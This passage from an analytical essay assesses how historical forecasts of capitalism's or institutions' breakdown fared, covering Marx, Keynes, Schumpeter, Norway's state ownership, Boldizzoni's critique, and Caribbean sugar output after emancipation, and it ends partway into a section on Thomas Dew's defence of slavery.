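# How well have forecasts of institutional breakdown from social and technological change performed?

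## What would count as a forecast of breakdown coming true?

Forecasts of institutional breakdown are predictions that a reform or a new technology will end the basic rules of an economy. People have made them for at least two centuries. Defenders of slavery predicted that abolition would ruin commerce, opponents of a wider franchise predicted that workers with votes would abolish property, and Karl Marx and many later socialists predicted that capitalism would destroy itself. The newest forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in most accounts by taking over most of the paid work that people now do.

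The old forecasts are hard to check because people disagree about what was supposed to end. Harris and Delanty (2023), in *What is capitalism?*, find that social scientists still have no widely accepted definition of capitalism. As The Nation's *How Will Capitalism End?* points out, uncertainty about what capitalism is leads to uncertainty about how it could end.

### Orders and how they change

An economic order is the set of basic rules by which a society decides who owns productive assets, who works for whom, and how goods reach people. In *Socialism*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner describes one such order, the centrally planned economy, in which the government controls all the means of production. The Soviet Union is the usual example. In a market economy, such as Japan today, private owners hold most productive assets and prices allocate most goods and labour.

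Adaptation changes laws, taxes, firms or jobs but leaves the basic rules in place. In the 1880s the German government made employers and workers pay for sickness and accident insurance, but factory owners still owned their factories and hired people to work in them. Transformation gradually replaces one or more of the basic rules without a collapse. English lords gave up serf labour over roughly two centuries after the Black Death, and by the end they had tenants who paid rent and labourers who worked for wages. Rupture replaces the basic rules within a few years, and large numbers of people usually lose property or legal status. The Bolsheviks took over land, banks and large industry within a year of seizing power in Russia in 1917.

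### What makes a forecast scoreable

To be checkable, a forecast must include a mechanism, a place, a date, and an outcome that an outsider could observe. An invented example is "Falling profits will drive British workers to seize the factories by 1900, and the state will then own most of industry." Famous forecasters were seldom this specific, and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser found the same vagueness in a review of old long-range forecasts.

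No evidence can count against a forecast of breakdown that has no deadline. The conservative economist Joseph Schumpeter made such a forecast about capitalism. According to *Capitalism's Nine Lives*, Ryan Cooper's book review in Washington Monthly, Schumpeter rejected Marx's account of the cause and suggested that intellectuals might help labour activists undermine the system, but he agreed with Marx that it "would break down eventually".

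Judging a forecast means checking its mechanism as well as its outcome. Suppose a forecaster expects falling profits to end private industry in some country, and an invading army ends it instead. The forecaster was right about the outcome, but the case doesn't show that falling profits can end private industry.

Dates also settle when to stop waiting. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that within a century people in rich countries would live in unprecedented leisure and would find the hoarding of money disgusting. Cooper judges Keynes remarkably close on production and lists the rest among predictions that have not come to pass. Keynes's century runs to 2030, though, so a scorer in 2026 has to leave that part open. (It would be hard to score even then, because Keynes never said how one would measure the disgust.)

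Conditional warnings need separate treatment. Suppose a minister in 1900 warns that strikers will take over the mines unless parliament shortens the working day. If parliament shortens it and the mines stay in private hands, we can't tell whether the minister was right, because the warning could be tested only if parliament refused. The warning may have been both correct and useful if it prompted parliament to act. Counting such a warning as a false alarm, meaning a forecast of rupture that no rupture followed in the time and place named, makes past forecasters look worse than they were. But a forecaster whose predicted revolution never happened can also claim afterwards that reform prevented it. A fair rule is to accept a condition only if the forecaster stated it beforehand and said which reform would be enough.

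### Heilbroner's definition and Cooper's objection

Two people who define capitalism differently can score the same forecast of capitalism's end in opposite ways, even if it gives a date and a place. *Foretelling the End of Capitalism* (Boldizzoni, 2020), a history of failed forecasts, borrows a definition from Heilbroner's *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974). Heilbroner defines capitalism as an economic order in which a minority class privately owns the means of production and a market system determines incomes and distributes what the economy produces. Boldizzoni adds that people without property must be free to sell their labour by contract.

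Blogcritics gives a longer version of Heilbroner's definition of capitalism, which also includes a "bourgeois" culture whose most important feature is the drive for wealth. The addition matters for judging Keynes's forecast, because if people stopped caring about getting rich while owners and markets carried on as before, capitalism would have ended by the longer definition but not the shorter one.

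Cooper takes the shorter version and argues that several rich countries no longer fit it. He starts with the welfare state, which gives income to people who do not work. By his figures, social programmes account for 11 percent of GDP in South Korea, 31 percent in France, and about a fifth on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Newer data support his argument more strongly, if anything. The OECD's *Social spending* puts the average at about 21 percent in 2022. The OECD's *Social policy* gives just over 30 percent for France that year, and shows the average for 17 member countries rising from 7.9 percent in 1960 to 17.9 percent in 2000. Asia Business Daily's *Welfare Budget Grows Rapidly, but Direction Lacking* (2026) reports that South Korea had reached 15.2 percent by 2021.

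The facts are correct, but they don't obviously conflict with the definition. Even where public programmes distribute a fifth of output, most income comes from wages, profits and rents, and pensioners spend their pensions in shops.

On wages, Cooper says that a labour market no longer sets pay when unions and employers negotiate it. He reports that union contracts cover 12 percent of workers in the United States, against 90 percent in Sweden, 96 percent in Belgium and 98 percent in Austria. The high figures have held up where there is newer data. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* lists Belgium at 100 percent and France at 98 percent for 2024. But the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* shows coverage across member countries falling from 47 percent in 1985 to 33.6 percent in 2023/24,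 and staying high only where agreements span many employers, usually a whole sector. The wage argument also seems the weakest part of the objection in principle, because a negotiated wage is still a price, and the people who earn it still sell their labour to whoever owns the firm.

### The Norwegian case

Public ownership in Norway is much harder to dismiss. Cooper reports that the Norwegian state's assets equal 331 percent of GDP, that public bodies own about a third of the country's stock market, and that the state owns 75 percent of national wealth, excluding owner-occupied homes. If the last figure means what it seems to mean, no private minority owns Norway's means of production.

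That figure closely matches the 76 percent for 2015 in *The State Owns 76% of Norway's Non-Home Wealth* (People's Policy Project, 2018), though the 76 percent is a rough estimate. The national accounts gave no total for mortgage debt, so the think tank estimated it by multiplying the average homeowner's remaining mortgage by 82 percent of the number of households. It then used this estimate to subtract home equity from total wealth. Including home equity, the state's share was 58.6 percent.

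Newer accounts suggest that the scale is right. Statistics Norway's *Financial wealth exceeds NOK 25 trillion* puts the government's net financial wealth in mid-2026 at about 4.5 times GDP. Its *Financial accounts for households in 2025* puts the net wealth of all Norwegian households, homes included, at just under NOK 12 trillion at the end of 2024, less than half the government's.

But 90 percent of the government's financial wealth is in its oil fund, which must invest outside Norway and owns about 1.5 percent of listed shares worldwide, according to Fortune's *How sparsely populated Norway amassed $1.8 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2025). Abroad, the Norwegian state is therefore a small shareholder in a very large number of private companies. The state's share of wealth also moves with share prices. In the second quarter of 2026, revaluations, mostly of shares, added about NOK 2,200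 billion to the government's wealth. A test based only on the state's share of wealth can therefore count Norway as less capitalist after world share prices rise, which is surely not what Heilbroner meant.

The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries calls private ownership "the main rule" in Norwegian business. Its *What the State owns* (2026) lists state stakes of 67 percent in the oil company Equinor, 54 percent in the telecom company Telenor, and only 34 percent in DNB, the largest bank, which Cooper counts as state-owned. Timmermans (2026), in *It is troubling to see how little of the state’s enormous dividend*, supports Cooper's claim that the state owns a third of the stock market, citing the same fraction from the government's latest ownership report.

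How the state behaves as an owner matters too. The ministry's declared goal for Equinor, Telenor and DNB is the highest possible return over time. *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* traces this to a political compromise, in which Norwegians trusted the state as a passive, private-style owner but distrusted it as an active industrialist. An essay from the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, argues that public and co-operative firms in the Nordic countries differ fundamentally from capitalist ones because they do not exist to earn money for absentee shareholders. That may be true of an opera house or a hospital trust, but it fits Equinor badly, given the ministry's goal.

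The best reply on Cooper's side is that oil money doesn't explain everything. People's Policy Project's *The Norwegian Government Owns Most of the Country's Wealth* (2018) shows that the state already owned 40 percent of national wealth before the oil fund received its first deposit in 1996. A newer version of the argument, which the Irish Times (2025) attributes to Dragsted's book *Nordic Socialism*, treats the Nordic countries as mixed economies and counts public ownership, co-ops and mutual banks as their socialist parts. This view has some merit, but if capitalism is a matter of degree, its end is no longer an event, and a forecaster can claim partial success almost anywhere.

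Heilbroner would probably have rejected the objection. He counted Sweden among the capitalist countries, according to Blogcritics, and meant the definition to describe an ideal type, a simplified model that no country matches exactly. In *Dissent* in 1978, he treated welfare measures as ways to relieve capitalism's ailments. Boldizzoni recommends social democracy and likewise sees it as a way for the state to govern capitalism.

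Much of the dispute depends on which capital one counts. Private owners hold most of the businesses that operate in Norway, but the state holds most of the wealth, excluding homes, that belongs to Norwegians. By the second measure, some "failed" forecasts were half right. Socialists correctly expected collective ownership to displace private ownership, but Norway got there without a revolution and, in Cooper's view, without ill effects. By the first measure, which is closer to the definition of a market economy given above, Norway has adapted a great deal and is still a market economy. Norway is also unusual, since almost everywhere a minority still owns most of the wealth. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* reports that worldwide private wealth grew from about 350 percent of yearly income in 1995 to over 500 percent in 2025, while public wealth stagnated, and that the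 poorer half of the population owns no more than 5 percent of wealth in any region.

### Which forecasts people remember

Anyone who wants to turn the record into a probability needs a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. An insurer who has seen 3 in 1,000 wooden houses burn down in a year starts from a 0.3 percent chance that the next wooden house will burn down in a year. The comparable cases, here the wooden houses, are called the reference class, and adding brick houses to it would change the rate.

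For forecasts of breakdown, nobody has a full list of the houses. Suppose 200 people make predictions about a country, 50 of them predict rupture, and no rupture comes. A historian who collects prophecies of doom finds 50 forecasts, all wrong. The whole group was right 150 times out of 200, but the 150 said that things would go on much as before, and hardly anyone reprints that. Selection can also flatter forecasters, because a prophet whose revolution did arrive becomes famous for it. (Survivorship bias, the error of judging risk only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed, is a related problem with the orders themselves.)

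The forecasters in Boldizzoni's collection are also almost all European and American, as the University of Oxford's *The long history of forecasting capitalism's demise* observes, so the collection provides little evidence of how people elsewhere judged their own economies. A collection like this is good evidence of the kinds of mistake that prominent thinkers made, but it can't provide a success rate. That would require choosing a source in advance, such as every speech in one parliamentary debate, and scoring every prediction in it, including the unremarkable ones.

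### Four grades

Once a forecast is specific enough to score and its date has passed, the outcome gets one of four grades.

1. Rupture as forecast: the basic rules gave way in the place and time named, through the mechanism that the forecaster described.
2. Rupture by another route: the rules gave way there and then, but something else caused it.
3. Transformation: one or more of the basic rules changed gradually, without a collapse.
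4. Adaptation only: laws, taxes, firms or jobs may have changed, and the basic rules stayed.

A forecast of rupture is a false alarm if either of the last two outcomes occurs, though a more defensible one if the outcome is transformation. A rupture that forecasters did not predict is a miss.

Cooper recounts that many socialists believed the Great Depression was capitalism's final crisis. This forecast is simple to test in the United States, where the mechanism was the slump and the observable outcome would have been private owners losing most of the country's industry. The forecasters set no common date, but if the Depression was the final crisis, capitalism had to end with it, so 1945 is a fair deadline. By then Congress had created federal old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, but private owners still held most of American industry, so the grade is adaptation only. If we tested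 the same forecast in Norway with the present day as the deadline, Cooper's reading would give transformation. The market-economy definition would again give adaptation only, but by a much narrower margin.

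## Did capitalism destroy itself as predicted?

The socialists who took the Great Depression for capitalism's final crisis were following Marx, who thought the ordinary pursuit of profit would eventually wreck the system. Other forecasters expected a quieter end, either because people would grow rich enough to stop caring about wealth or because prosperity would ruin the habits of work and saving that had created it. According to Leopold's *Are We There Yet?*, a 2020 review of Boldizzoni's history, Boldizzoni calls these three theories implosion, exhaustion and cultural involution, respectively. He adds a fourth, convergence, in which capitalism and socialism come to resemble each other, which is roughly how Cooper reads Norway.

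### Marx on the rate of profit

Marx believed that only labour creates new value. Workers produce more value in a day than they are paid, and owners keep this "surplus value" as profit. Competition forces each owner to buy machinery to undercut rivals. Once every firm has done so, wages make up a smaller share of what owners invest, and if profit comes only from workers, each pound invested earns less.

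Marx gives the arithmetic in *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 from manuscripts Marx left. The profit rate is *s* / (*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machinery and materials, and *v* is spending on wages. Suppose 100 workers together earn £100 a week and create £200 of new value, so the owners keep £100. If machinery and materials cost £50, the owners make £100 on £150, or 66⅔ percent. If they cost £400, the owners make the same £100 on £500, or 20 percent.

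Total profit can rise while the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, the rate halves from 33⅓ to 16⅔ percent, but total profit grows from 2 million to 3 million because owners have invested much more. Marx thought this combination was normal. The falling rate therefore can't by itself explain why capitalism would end. Leopold reports that Boldizzoni finds a different cause of breakdown in Marx's mature work, namely worsening crises that occur because industry produces more than people can afford to buy.

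Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, denies that a falling rate of profit follows from Marx's own definitions. According to a defender of Marx writing in Monthly Review (2014), he also denies that it would explain crises if it did. The rate can hold steady even when spending on machinery rises. An employer who spends £200 on machinery and materials and £100 on wages, and makes £100 of profit, earns 33⅓ percent. If the £200 doubles to £400, but better machines make food and clothing so cheap that £50 buys what £100 used to, wages can fall to £50. The workers still create £200 of value, so the employer keeps £150, which on £450 is again 33⅓ percent. A defender can reply that employers can never keep more than the whole £200, so the rate must eventually fall if spending on machinery keeps growing. But machines get cheaper too, so that spending may not keep growing. Marx listed such offsets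 himself and called the law a tendency, so only data can settle whether the rate has fallen.

Maito (2014), in *The historical transience of capital*, estimated profit rates for fourteen countries, some back to the nineteenth century, and found a clear downward trend with interruptions. In six rich countries, the average rate rose from 16 percent in 1932 to 27.3 percent in 1943, fell to 10.8 percent by 1982, and had recovered only to 14.6 percent by 2007. Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, put the world rate at 14 to 15 percent in the early 1960s and about 12 percent in the early 1980s, with a weak decline afterwards. They found that a rise in the share of output going to profit pushed the rate up, but a fall in output per unit of capital pushed it down by more, which is close to what Marx described.

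Other results fit Marx's prediction less well. Trofimov's *Profit rates in the developed capitalist economies* (2017) found good support for a steady decline in only three OECD countries, Canada, Portugal and the United States, while rates in Greece and Norway steadily rose. Duménil and Lévy's *Technology and distribution in managerial capitalism* (2016) divides American history since the late nineteenth century into five phases, three that fit Marx's falling rate of profit and two that show the reverse.

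Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. *Rates of return on capital across the world* reports that profit rates rose in rich, developing and post-communist countries between 1995 and 2007, whereas Rotta and Kumar (2023), in *Was Marx Right*, found that the world average fell between 2000 and 2014. Both findings can be true. In the industry data that Basu and colleagues used, the rate climbed until 2007 and then crashed in the financial crisis, so a study that ends in 2007 shows only the rise.

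The pace of the decline is a bigger problem for Marx than its direction. Basu and colleagues estimate that since 1981 the world rate of profit has fallen by an average of 0.09 percent of its own level each year. At that speed it would take about 770 years to halve. In a fixed set of 25 countries, the fall is 0.32 percent a year, and halving would still take more than two centuries. Recent profits don't suggest that an end is near either. International Viewpoint's *Global profits an upward turn* reports that annual profits in the United States have grown faster in the 2020s than they did in the 1980s, and predicts no slump in any major economy except Germany. Marx deserves some credit for the trend, but as a forecast of rupture, this one rates only "adaptation."

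### Wages, large firms and revolution

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described how capitalism had taken property from small, self-employed producers, and predicted that capitalists would in turn lose theirs to the workers. He expected fewer and fewer magnates to own industry, while the workers grew more miserable, more numerous and better organised, until they took it over.

If misery means low pay, the forecast failed. British wages stagnated for much of the early industrial period, but they rose by more than half after inflation in the second half of the nineteenth century, and workers in every rich country now earn several times what their predecessors did. Defenders point out that Marx also expected the worker's position to worsen whether pay was high or low, so he may have meant misery relative to the owners. Economists disagree about the level and trend of the labour share, but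 Basu and colleagues found that the profit share grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1960 and 2019, a total rise of about a quarter (or about 17 percent in the fixed group of 25 countries). That gives the relative version some support for that period. But relative misery is a weaker reason for the revolt Marx expected, because workers whose pay triples have much less reason to revolt, even if their employers' income quadruples.

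Marx did far better on concentration. He expected large firms to undercut and absorb small ones. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised a century of American tax statistics and found that the largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. They name Marx among those who had guessed that large firms' growing dominance might last.

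Kwon and colleagues warn that concentration can accompany either more or less competition, because a large chain may enter towns where a single local shop had no competitors. They also found no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales. Marx predicted fewer owners as well as larger firms. Firms did grow larger, but most American adults now own some shares, usually through a retirement account, even though the rich own most of the total.

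The forecast of revolution was wrong about where it would happen. The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) predicted that a middle-class revolution was about to break out in Germany and that a workers' revolution would follow immediately. This is one of the few forecasts in the tradition with a place and an approximate date. The middle-class revolution began within weeks but had failed by the summer of 1849, and no workers' revolution followed. Britain, the most industrial country of the time, never had one either. The successful communist revolutions came in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, both mostly peasant countries. Late in life, Marx and Engels allowed that a Russian revolution might set off one in the West, but they still expected capitalism to end in the advanced countries. The grade for Germany after 1848 and for Britain is adaptation only.

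Later Marxists split over whether capitalism would collapse by itself. New Left Review's *Waiting Game* recounts that the German social theorist Werner Sombart used "late capitalism" to mean the end of capitalism, while the Austrian Marxist Rudolf Hilferding saw only its latest phase. Lenin agreed with Hilferding and warned followers against assuming that capitalists would ever be in a hopeless position.

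### Running out of room

John Stuart Mill expected growth to stop. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he argued that as savings pile up, investors compete for a limited number of good projects and push profits down to a minimum at which people see no point in saving more. The economy then reaches a "stationary state", in which output no longer grows. Inventions, cheap imports, investment abroad, and crises that destroy capital postpone it. Mill gave no year, but he thought profits in Britain were already very close to the minimum. British output per person has since risen at least eightfold, so Mill badly underestimated how long growth could continue.

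Mill's forecast fits poorly in a history of capitalism's end, because owners and markets could continue in an economy that doesn't grow. Mill hoped that once growth stopped, people would spread wealth more evenly and reduce drudgery. In *Always Dying, Yet Never Dead*, an interview with Kaiser-Schatzlein (2020), Boldizzoni says that Mill never predicted that capitalism would inevitably end. Boldizzoni also doubts that an economy without growth would be so pleasant, because when total income stops growing, owners can gain only at the expense of wage earners. He links the slower growth of recent decades to rising inequality in this way.

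Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, thought that capitalism would run out of customers. In *The Historical Conditions of Accumulation*, the last part of *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), she objected that Marx's model of growth contained only capitalists and workers. Workers can buy only what their wages cover. Capitalists spend some of their profit on themselves and want to invest the rest, but she could not see who would buy the extra goods that the new investment produced. Her answer was peasants and craftspeople outside the capitalist economy, above all in the colonies. Capitalism therefore has to keep expanding into new territory, and as it does so it turns these outsiders into workers and capitalists. Once none are left, it can't grow. (Luxemburg expected revolution to come before that point.)

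Luxemburg's critics replied that investment creates its own customers. A mill owner who spends £60 of profit on new looms and extra workers gives the loom maker and the workers money to buy cloth. Luxemburg acknowledged that Marx's diagram, taken alone, allows this reading, but she dismissed it as "running in circles". This cycle can continue for a long time, however, if owners expect it to. The breakup of European empires after 1945 should have made the shortage of customers worse, but western Europe then had the fastest growth in its history. Luxemburg's condition hasn't strictly been met, because hundreds of millions of people still farm mainly to feed their own families. The outcome is therefore still open, though the evidence is mostly against her mechanism.

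### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, when most people were worried about the slump. In it he forecast leisure and an end to the love of money. He reasoned that even modest growth compounds. At 2 percent a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

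Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about 15 hours a week. Britain has already passed the bottom of that range, and the United States is well inside it. Working hours also fell, but by much less than he predicted. In OECD figures for 2023, the average worker put in about 1,800 hours a year in the United States and about 1,340 in Germany, or 35 and 26 hours a week when spread over 52 weeks.

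Keynes forecast plenty on the condition that there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The world then had its worst war, and its population quadrupled. These broken conditions don't excuse Keynes much, since the plenty arrived anyway without the leisure he expected. The weak step was his psychological assumption that people who had enough would want to stop seeking more. Boldizzoni, in the same interview, asks why wealth should lose its importance as long as some people have so much more of it than others. *The Economy as Utopia* (2024), an article on Keynes's interwar writings, reads them as promising that technology and abundance would eventually make "the economy" itself disappear.

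With four years left, the growth forecast has come true, but the forecast of a fifteen-hour week looks almost certain to fail. Little suggests that the love of money will end soon.

### Schumpeter, Bell and Marcuse

Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that capitalism's success would destroy it, which is almost the opposite of Marx's argument. Large firms would hand innovation to salaried teams, leaving the entrepreneur with nothing to do. Shareholders would replace the families who had built and run their own factories, and would not fight very hard to defend their property. Couples would pick up the habit of calculating costs, work out what children cost and have fewer of them, and people without heirs would have less reason to build up a fortune. Intellectuals, whom capitalism educates in large numbers, would turn the public against it.

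Several of these steps happened. Corporate laboratories became routine, shareholders are mostly distant from the firms they own, and nearly every rich country now has too few births to replace its population. But entrepreneurs did not disappear, and founders still run some of the world's largest companies. Private property also had many defenders, including governments across the rich world that sold off state industries from the 1980s. The grade so far is adaptation only, but Schumpeter called a century a "short run" in such matters, so by his standard the forecast can't be finally judged before 2042.

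Daniel Bell, an American sociologist, made a related forecast in *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976). In Leopold's summary, Bell argued that individualism once went with thrift and hard work, which supported the economy, but mass consumption taught people to want instant gratification, and this hedonism threatens the system that produced it. Bell gave no date or observable outcome, so one can test only the steps of his argument. Thrift did decline, as American households saved more than 10 percent of their income in the mid-1970s and have saved around 5 percent in recent years. But companies, pension funds and foreign lenders supplied capital instead, and the desire to consume gave people a reason to keep working.

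The philosopher Herbert Marcuse welcomed the same counterculture. He thought that capitalism kept people obedient by giving them false needs, for a newer car or a better television, and that the young rebels of the 1960s were beginning to refuse. For his forecast to come true, the refusal would have had to spread to people with ordinary jobs. Most of them never joined, and businesses were soon selling the rebels' music and clothes. Neither forecast had a deadline, so neither can be properly graded, but half a century later capitalism in the United States, the country both men mainly had in mind, has adapted rather than broken down.

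### Forecasts made after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 revived predictions of capitalism's end. Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist, argued in the essay *How Will Capitalism End?* (2014) that capitalism had undermined itself by defeating its opponents. Unions, socialist parties and regulators had kept it stable by restraining it. With them beaten, nothing would check the slow growth, rising debt and rising inequality of recent decades. Streeck expected a long decay with no new order to follow. His diagnosis is plausible, but his forecast is almost impossible to score, because such a decay would be hard to distinguish from capitalism merely doing badly.

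Immanuel Wallerstein and Randall Collins, two American sociologists, made riskier forecasts in *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* (2013), a book they wrote with three colleagues. Wallerstein thought that three costs had been rising for centuries: wages, because firms were running out of cheap rural labour; materials and waste disposal, because firms could no longer dump their waste for free; and taxes. He expected these costs to reduce profits until investors abandoned capitalism, and a different system, whether better or worse, to replace it by about 2050. On wages, at least, the evidence so far suggests the opposite, since Basu and colleagues found that the profit share rose both before and after 1980.

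Collins, who had earlier forecast the decline of the Soviet Union, expected computers to displace middle-class workers as machines had displaced manual workers. New kinds of jobs, new markets abroad, finance, government employment and longer schooling had all absorbed displaced workers in the past, but Collins argued that each was becoming less able to do so. He placed the crisis between about 2030 and 2050 and thought that capitalism could not survive once roughly half the workforce had no work. This is the most checkable forecast of the group because Collins gave a mechanism, a period and an unemployment rate that can be compared with public figures. It is still too early to judge whether he was right.

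### Boldizzoni's diagnosis

Boldizzoni concludes that the forecasts all failed, and for shared reasons. In Leopold's list of those reasons, forecasters generalised from too little evidence, exaggerated whichever trend they had noticed, saw only two options where there were many, and treated society like a machine or an organism. Their faith in progress also led them to assume that something better must be on its way. Boldizzoni tells Kaiser-Schatzlein that what drove each forecast "ultimately boils down to either desire or fear". He also finds that forecasters have grown more cautious over two centuries, though they have at times returned to predicting catastrophe, often after a slump.

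But we can't show that a forecast is wrong by pointing to the forecaster's motive. A patient who dreads cancer may still have it, and Schumpeter compared himself to a doctor who predicts a death without wishing for it. To show that strong feelings cause bad forecasts, Boldizzoni would need to compare forecasters who longed for or dreaded the end of capitalism with forecasters who didn't care either way. If both groups were right equally often, strong feelings wouldn't explain the bad forecasts. Boldizzoni's history doesn't include the second group.

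His best pairs of thinkers count against the simplest version of the idea, that forecasters predict what they want to happen. Bell feared what Marcuse hoped for, and Schumpeter admired the bourgeois world that Keynes disliked, yet both men in each pair read the same signs as evidence of decline. Wishful thinking might explain the forecasts of Marcuse and Keynes, but not those of Bell and Schumpeter, who would surely have preferred to believe that capitalism was safe. Motive is a good reason to check whether a forecaster left out awkward evidence, but little more than that.

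Faith in progress has the same weakness, since many people who expected capitalism to thrive also believed in progress. Leopold also questions whether all of Boldizzoni's targets thought progress inevitable. Daniel Luban, writing in The Nation, objects that some of them never predicted an early end to capitalism and were more interested in why it lasted. He asks what a correct forecast would have been in 1920, given that the next decades brought a depression and a world war, then unprecedented prosperity. This is a fair objection to a blanket verdict on the forecasts, but it has less force when a forecast named a place and a date, as the one about Germany in 1848 did.

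Boldizzoni's most ambitious claim is that forecasters missed how deeply capitalism is rooted in two Western values, hierarchy and individualism, which change only over centuries. Leopold replies that the *Communist Manifesto* discusses both in its opening paragraphs. The Nation cites Alyssa Battistoni's objection that culture and capitalism shape each other, so culture can't be treated as just the cause, and adds that hierarchy is hardly unique to the West. East and West Germany are also a hard case for Boldizzoni, because they shared a culture in 1945 and then lived under opposite economic orders for forty years. He could answer that the Soviet army imposed one of those orders, but that would mean armies can override culture, so forecasters have to consider both.

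A review of the book from the left, in CounterPunch, objects that Boldizzoni's explanations for the failed forecasts are all psychological. It offers material ones: early socialists underestimated how far capitalism could adapt and how much workers could win from it, overlooked the support that rich economies drew from empire, and assumed that owners would not fight back. These explanations have the advantage that one can check them country by country, and they fit the record above better than a theory about the forecasters' minds. Marx's forecast about misery, for example, went wrong because wages rose.

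Boldizzoni himself forecasts that capitalism will shrink back to the West and go through "a more or less long period of strong instability" there. The Nation asks why a non-capitalist future should be so remote if, as he holds, Brazil, Russia, India and China aren't capitalist. Boldizzoni also thinks capitalism will give way to something else over the next few centuries, so gradually that people will hardly notice. That forecast is too vague about timing for anyone ever to say that its date had passed.

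## Did abolition, factory laws and votes for workers ruin economies as predicted?

Many defenders of property predicted that ending slavery, shortening factory hours and giving workers the vote would be disastrous for capitalism. These forecasts are easier to score than most socialist forecasts that capitalism would break down by itself, because each reform became law on a known date and people kept figures on what happened next.

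### Sugar after slavery

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean. From August 1834 most of those freed had to serve as "apprentices", who owed their former masters about forty hours of unpaid work a week. The apprentices became fully free in August 1838.

Planters' expectations depended on how much spare land their colony had. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, report that planters in Barbados and Antigua owned almost all the land, so they thought freed people would have to keep working for them. Trinidad and British Guiana (now Guyana) had plenty of empty land, and Jamaica had mountains and abandoned estates. Planters there expected workers to leave and farm for themselves, which would push up wages and bankrupt the estates. Leading Tories and some abolitionists agreed.

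*The Ordeal of Free Labor in the British West Indies* (1861), by the New York journalist William Sewell, gives export figures for four of these colonies. Sheridan's *Changing Sugar Technology and the Labour Nexus in the British Caribbean, 1750-1900* gives the tonnage that reached Britain from Jamaica.

| Colony | Planters' forecast | Sugar before emancipation (million lb a year) | Sugar in 1856–60 (million lb a year) |
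|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Little change | 33 | 78 |
| Antigua | Little change | 20 | 24 |
| Trinidad | Ruin | 37 | 62 |
| British Guiana | Ruin | 98 | 101 |
| Jamaica | Ruin | 148 | 51 |

Sewell reported that the first four colonies' combined annual exports rose by 77.7 million pounds. But Jamaica's fell by about 96 million, so the five colonies together exported 5 or 6 percent less than before.

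The planters' forecasts look more accurate than their reputation suggests. They correctly predicted that Barbados and Antigua would manage and that Jamaica's sugar industry would collapse. Even British Guiana, which later recovered, first went through a terrible fifteen years. According to The National Archives' *‘The Great Experiment’*, the number of working plantations there fell from 308 in 1838 to 173 in 1853, and nearly 60 percent of the estates changed owners through bankruptcy. On one estate, the cost of producing a hundredweight of sugar rose from under 7 shillings in the early 1830s to about 40 shillings just after full freedom. In Trinidad, the governor reported in 1847 that only 17 of 193 estates made a profit.

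Both colonies recovered with the help of indentured workers, whose contracts tied them to an estate for a fixed term. The recovery is weak evidence that plantations could have prospered with workers who were free to leave. According to Country Studies, nearly half a million indentured workers came to the British West Indies from India between 1838 and 1917, 145,000 of them to Trinidad. Planters also used force against the former slaves. Dippel and colleagues found that wages jumped in 1838 but had fallen back by 1848, as planters learned to use colonial laws, courts and police to stop people from farming for themselves.

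Emancipation may not have caused all of Jamaica's collapse, because sugar output there had been declining for decades, from a peak of 86,640 tons a year in 1801–05 to 65,896 in 1831–35. The end of protection can't explain most of the fall, since output had already halved by 1846, when Parliament began to remove the duties that had protected colonial sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Griffith Hughes (2003) gives an average of 68,465 tons a year for 1824–33 and 33,431 for 1839–46.

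Sewell blamed absentee owners, debt and bad management, and said that no estate had closed for lack of labour alone. The island's commissioner of roads told him that he employed 3,000 men and could get another thousand whenever he liked. Planters had wrongly predicted that freed people wouldn't work, but they were largely right that freed people would avoid the plantations, at least at the wages and on the terms that planters offered. Griffith Hughes adds that the planters, expecting a labour shortage, made things worse by planting fewer new canes and cutting others too early.

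Sugar exports are also a poor measure of how the freed people fared. Sheridan cites an estimate that a typical Jamaican slave worked 4,000 hours a year, or about 77 hours a week. If people leave that life to grow their own food and sell the surplus at market, exports fall even though most of the population is better off.

The forecasts concerned both the plantation order, in which some people owned others and made them grow sugar, and the wider market economy. Parliament ended the plantation order within five years, a rupture that the reformers intended. The market economy carried on. Buyers took over bankrupt estates, workers earned wages, smallholders sold food, and the yearly imports of Sewell's four colonies rose from $8.8 million to $14.6 million. The change had little effect on Britain, because the West Indies' share of its trade had already dropped from 20 percent in 1815 to 10 percent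 in the 1820s. As a forecast about commerce in general, the warning rates "adaptation only".

### Cotton after slavery

Thomas Dew, a Virginia professor, wrote the American South's best-known economic defence of slavery, *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature of 1831 and 1832*. It opposed plans to free Virginia's slaves and send them elsewhere. Dew valued the slaves at about $100 million and all the state's land and houses at $206 million. He argued that most of the land's value would disappear with the people who worked it, and that Virginia would become a wilderness. William Harper's *Memoir on Slavery* credited Dew with saving the slave states from "a common ruin".

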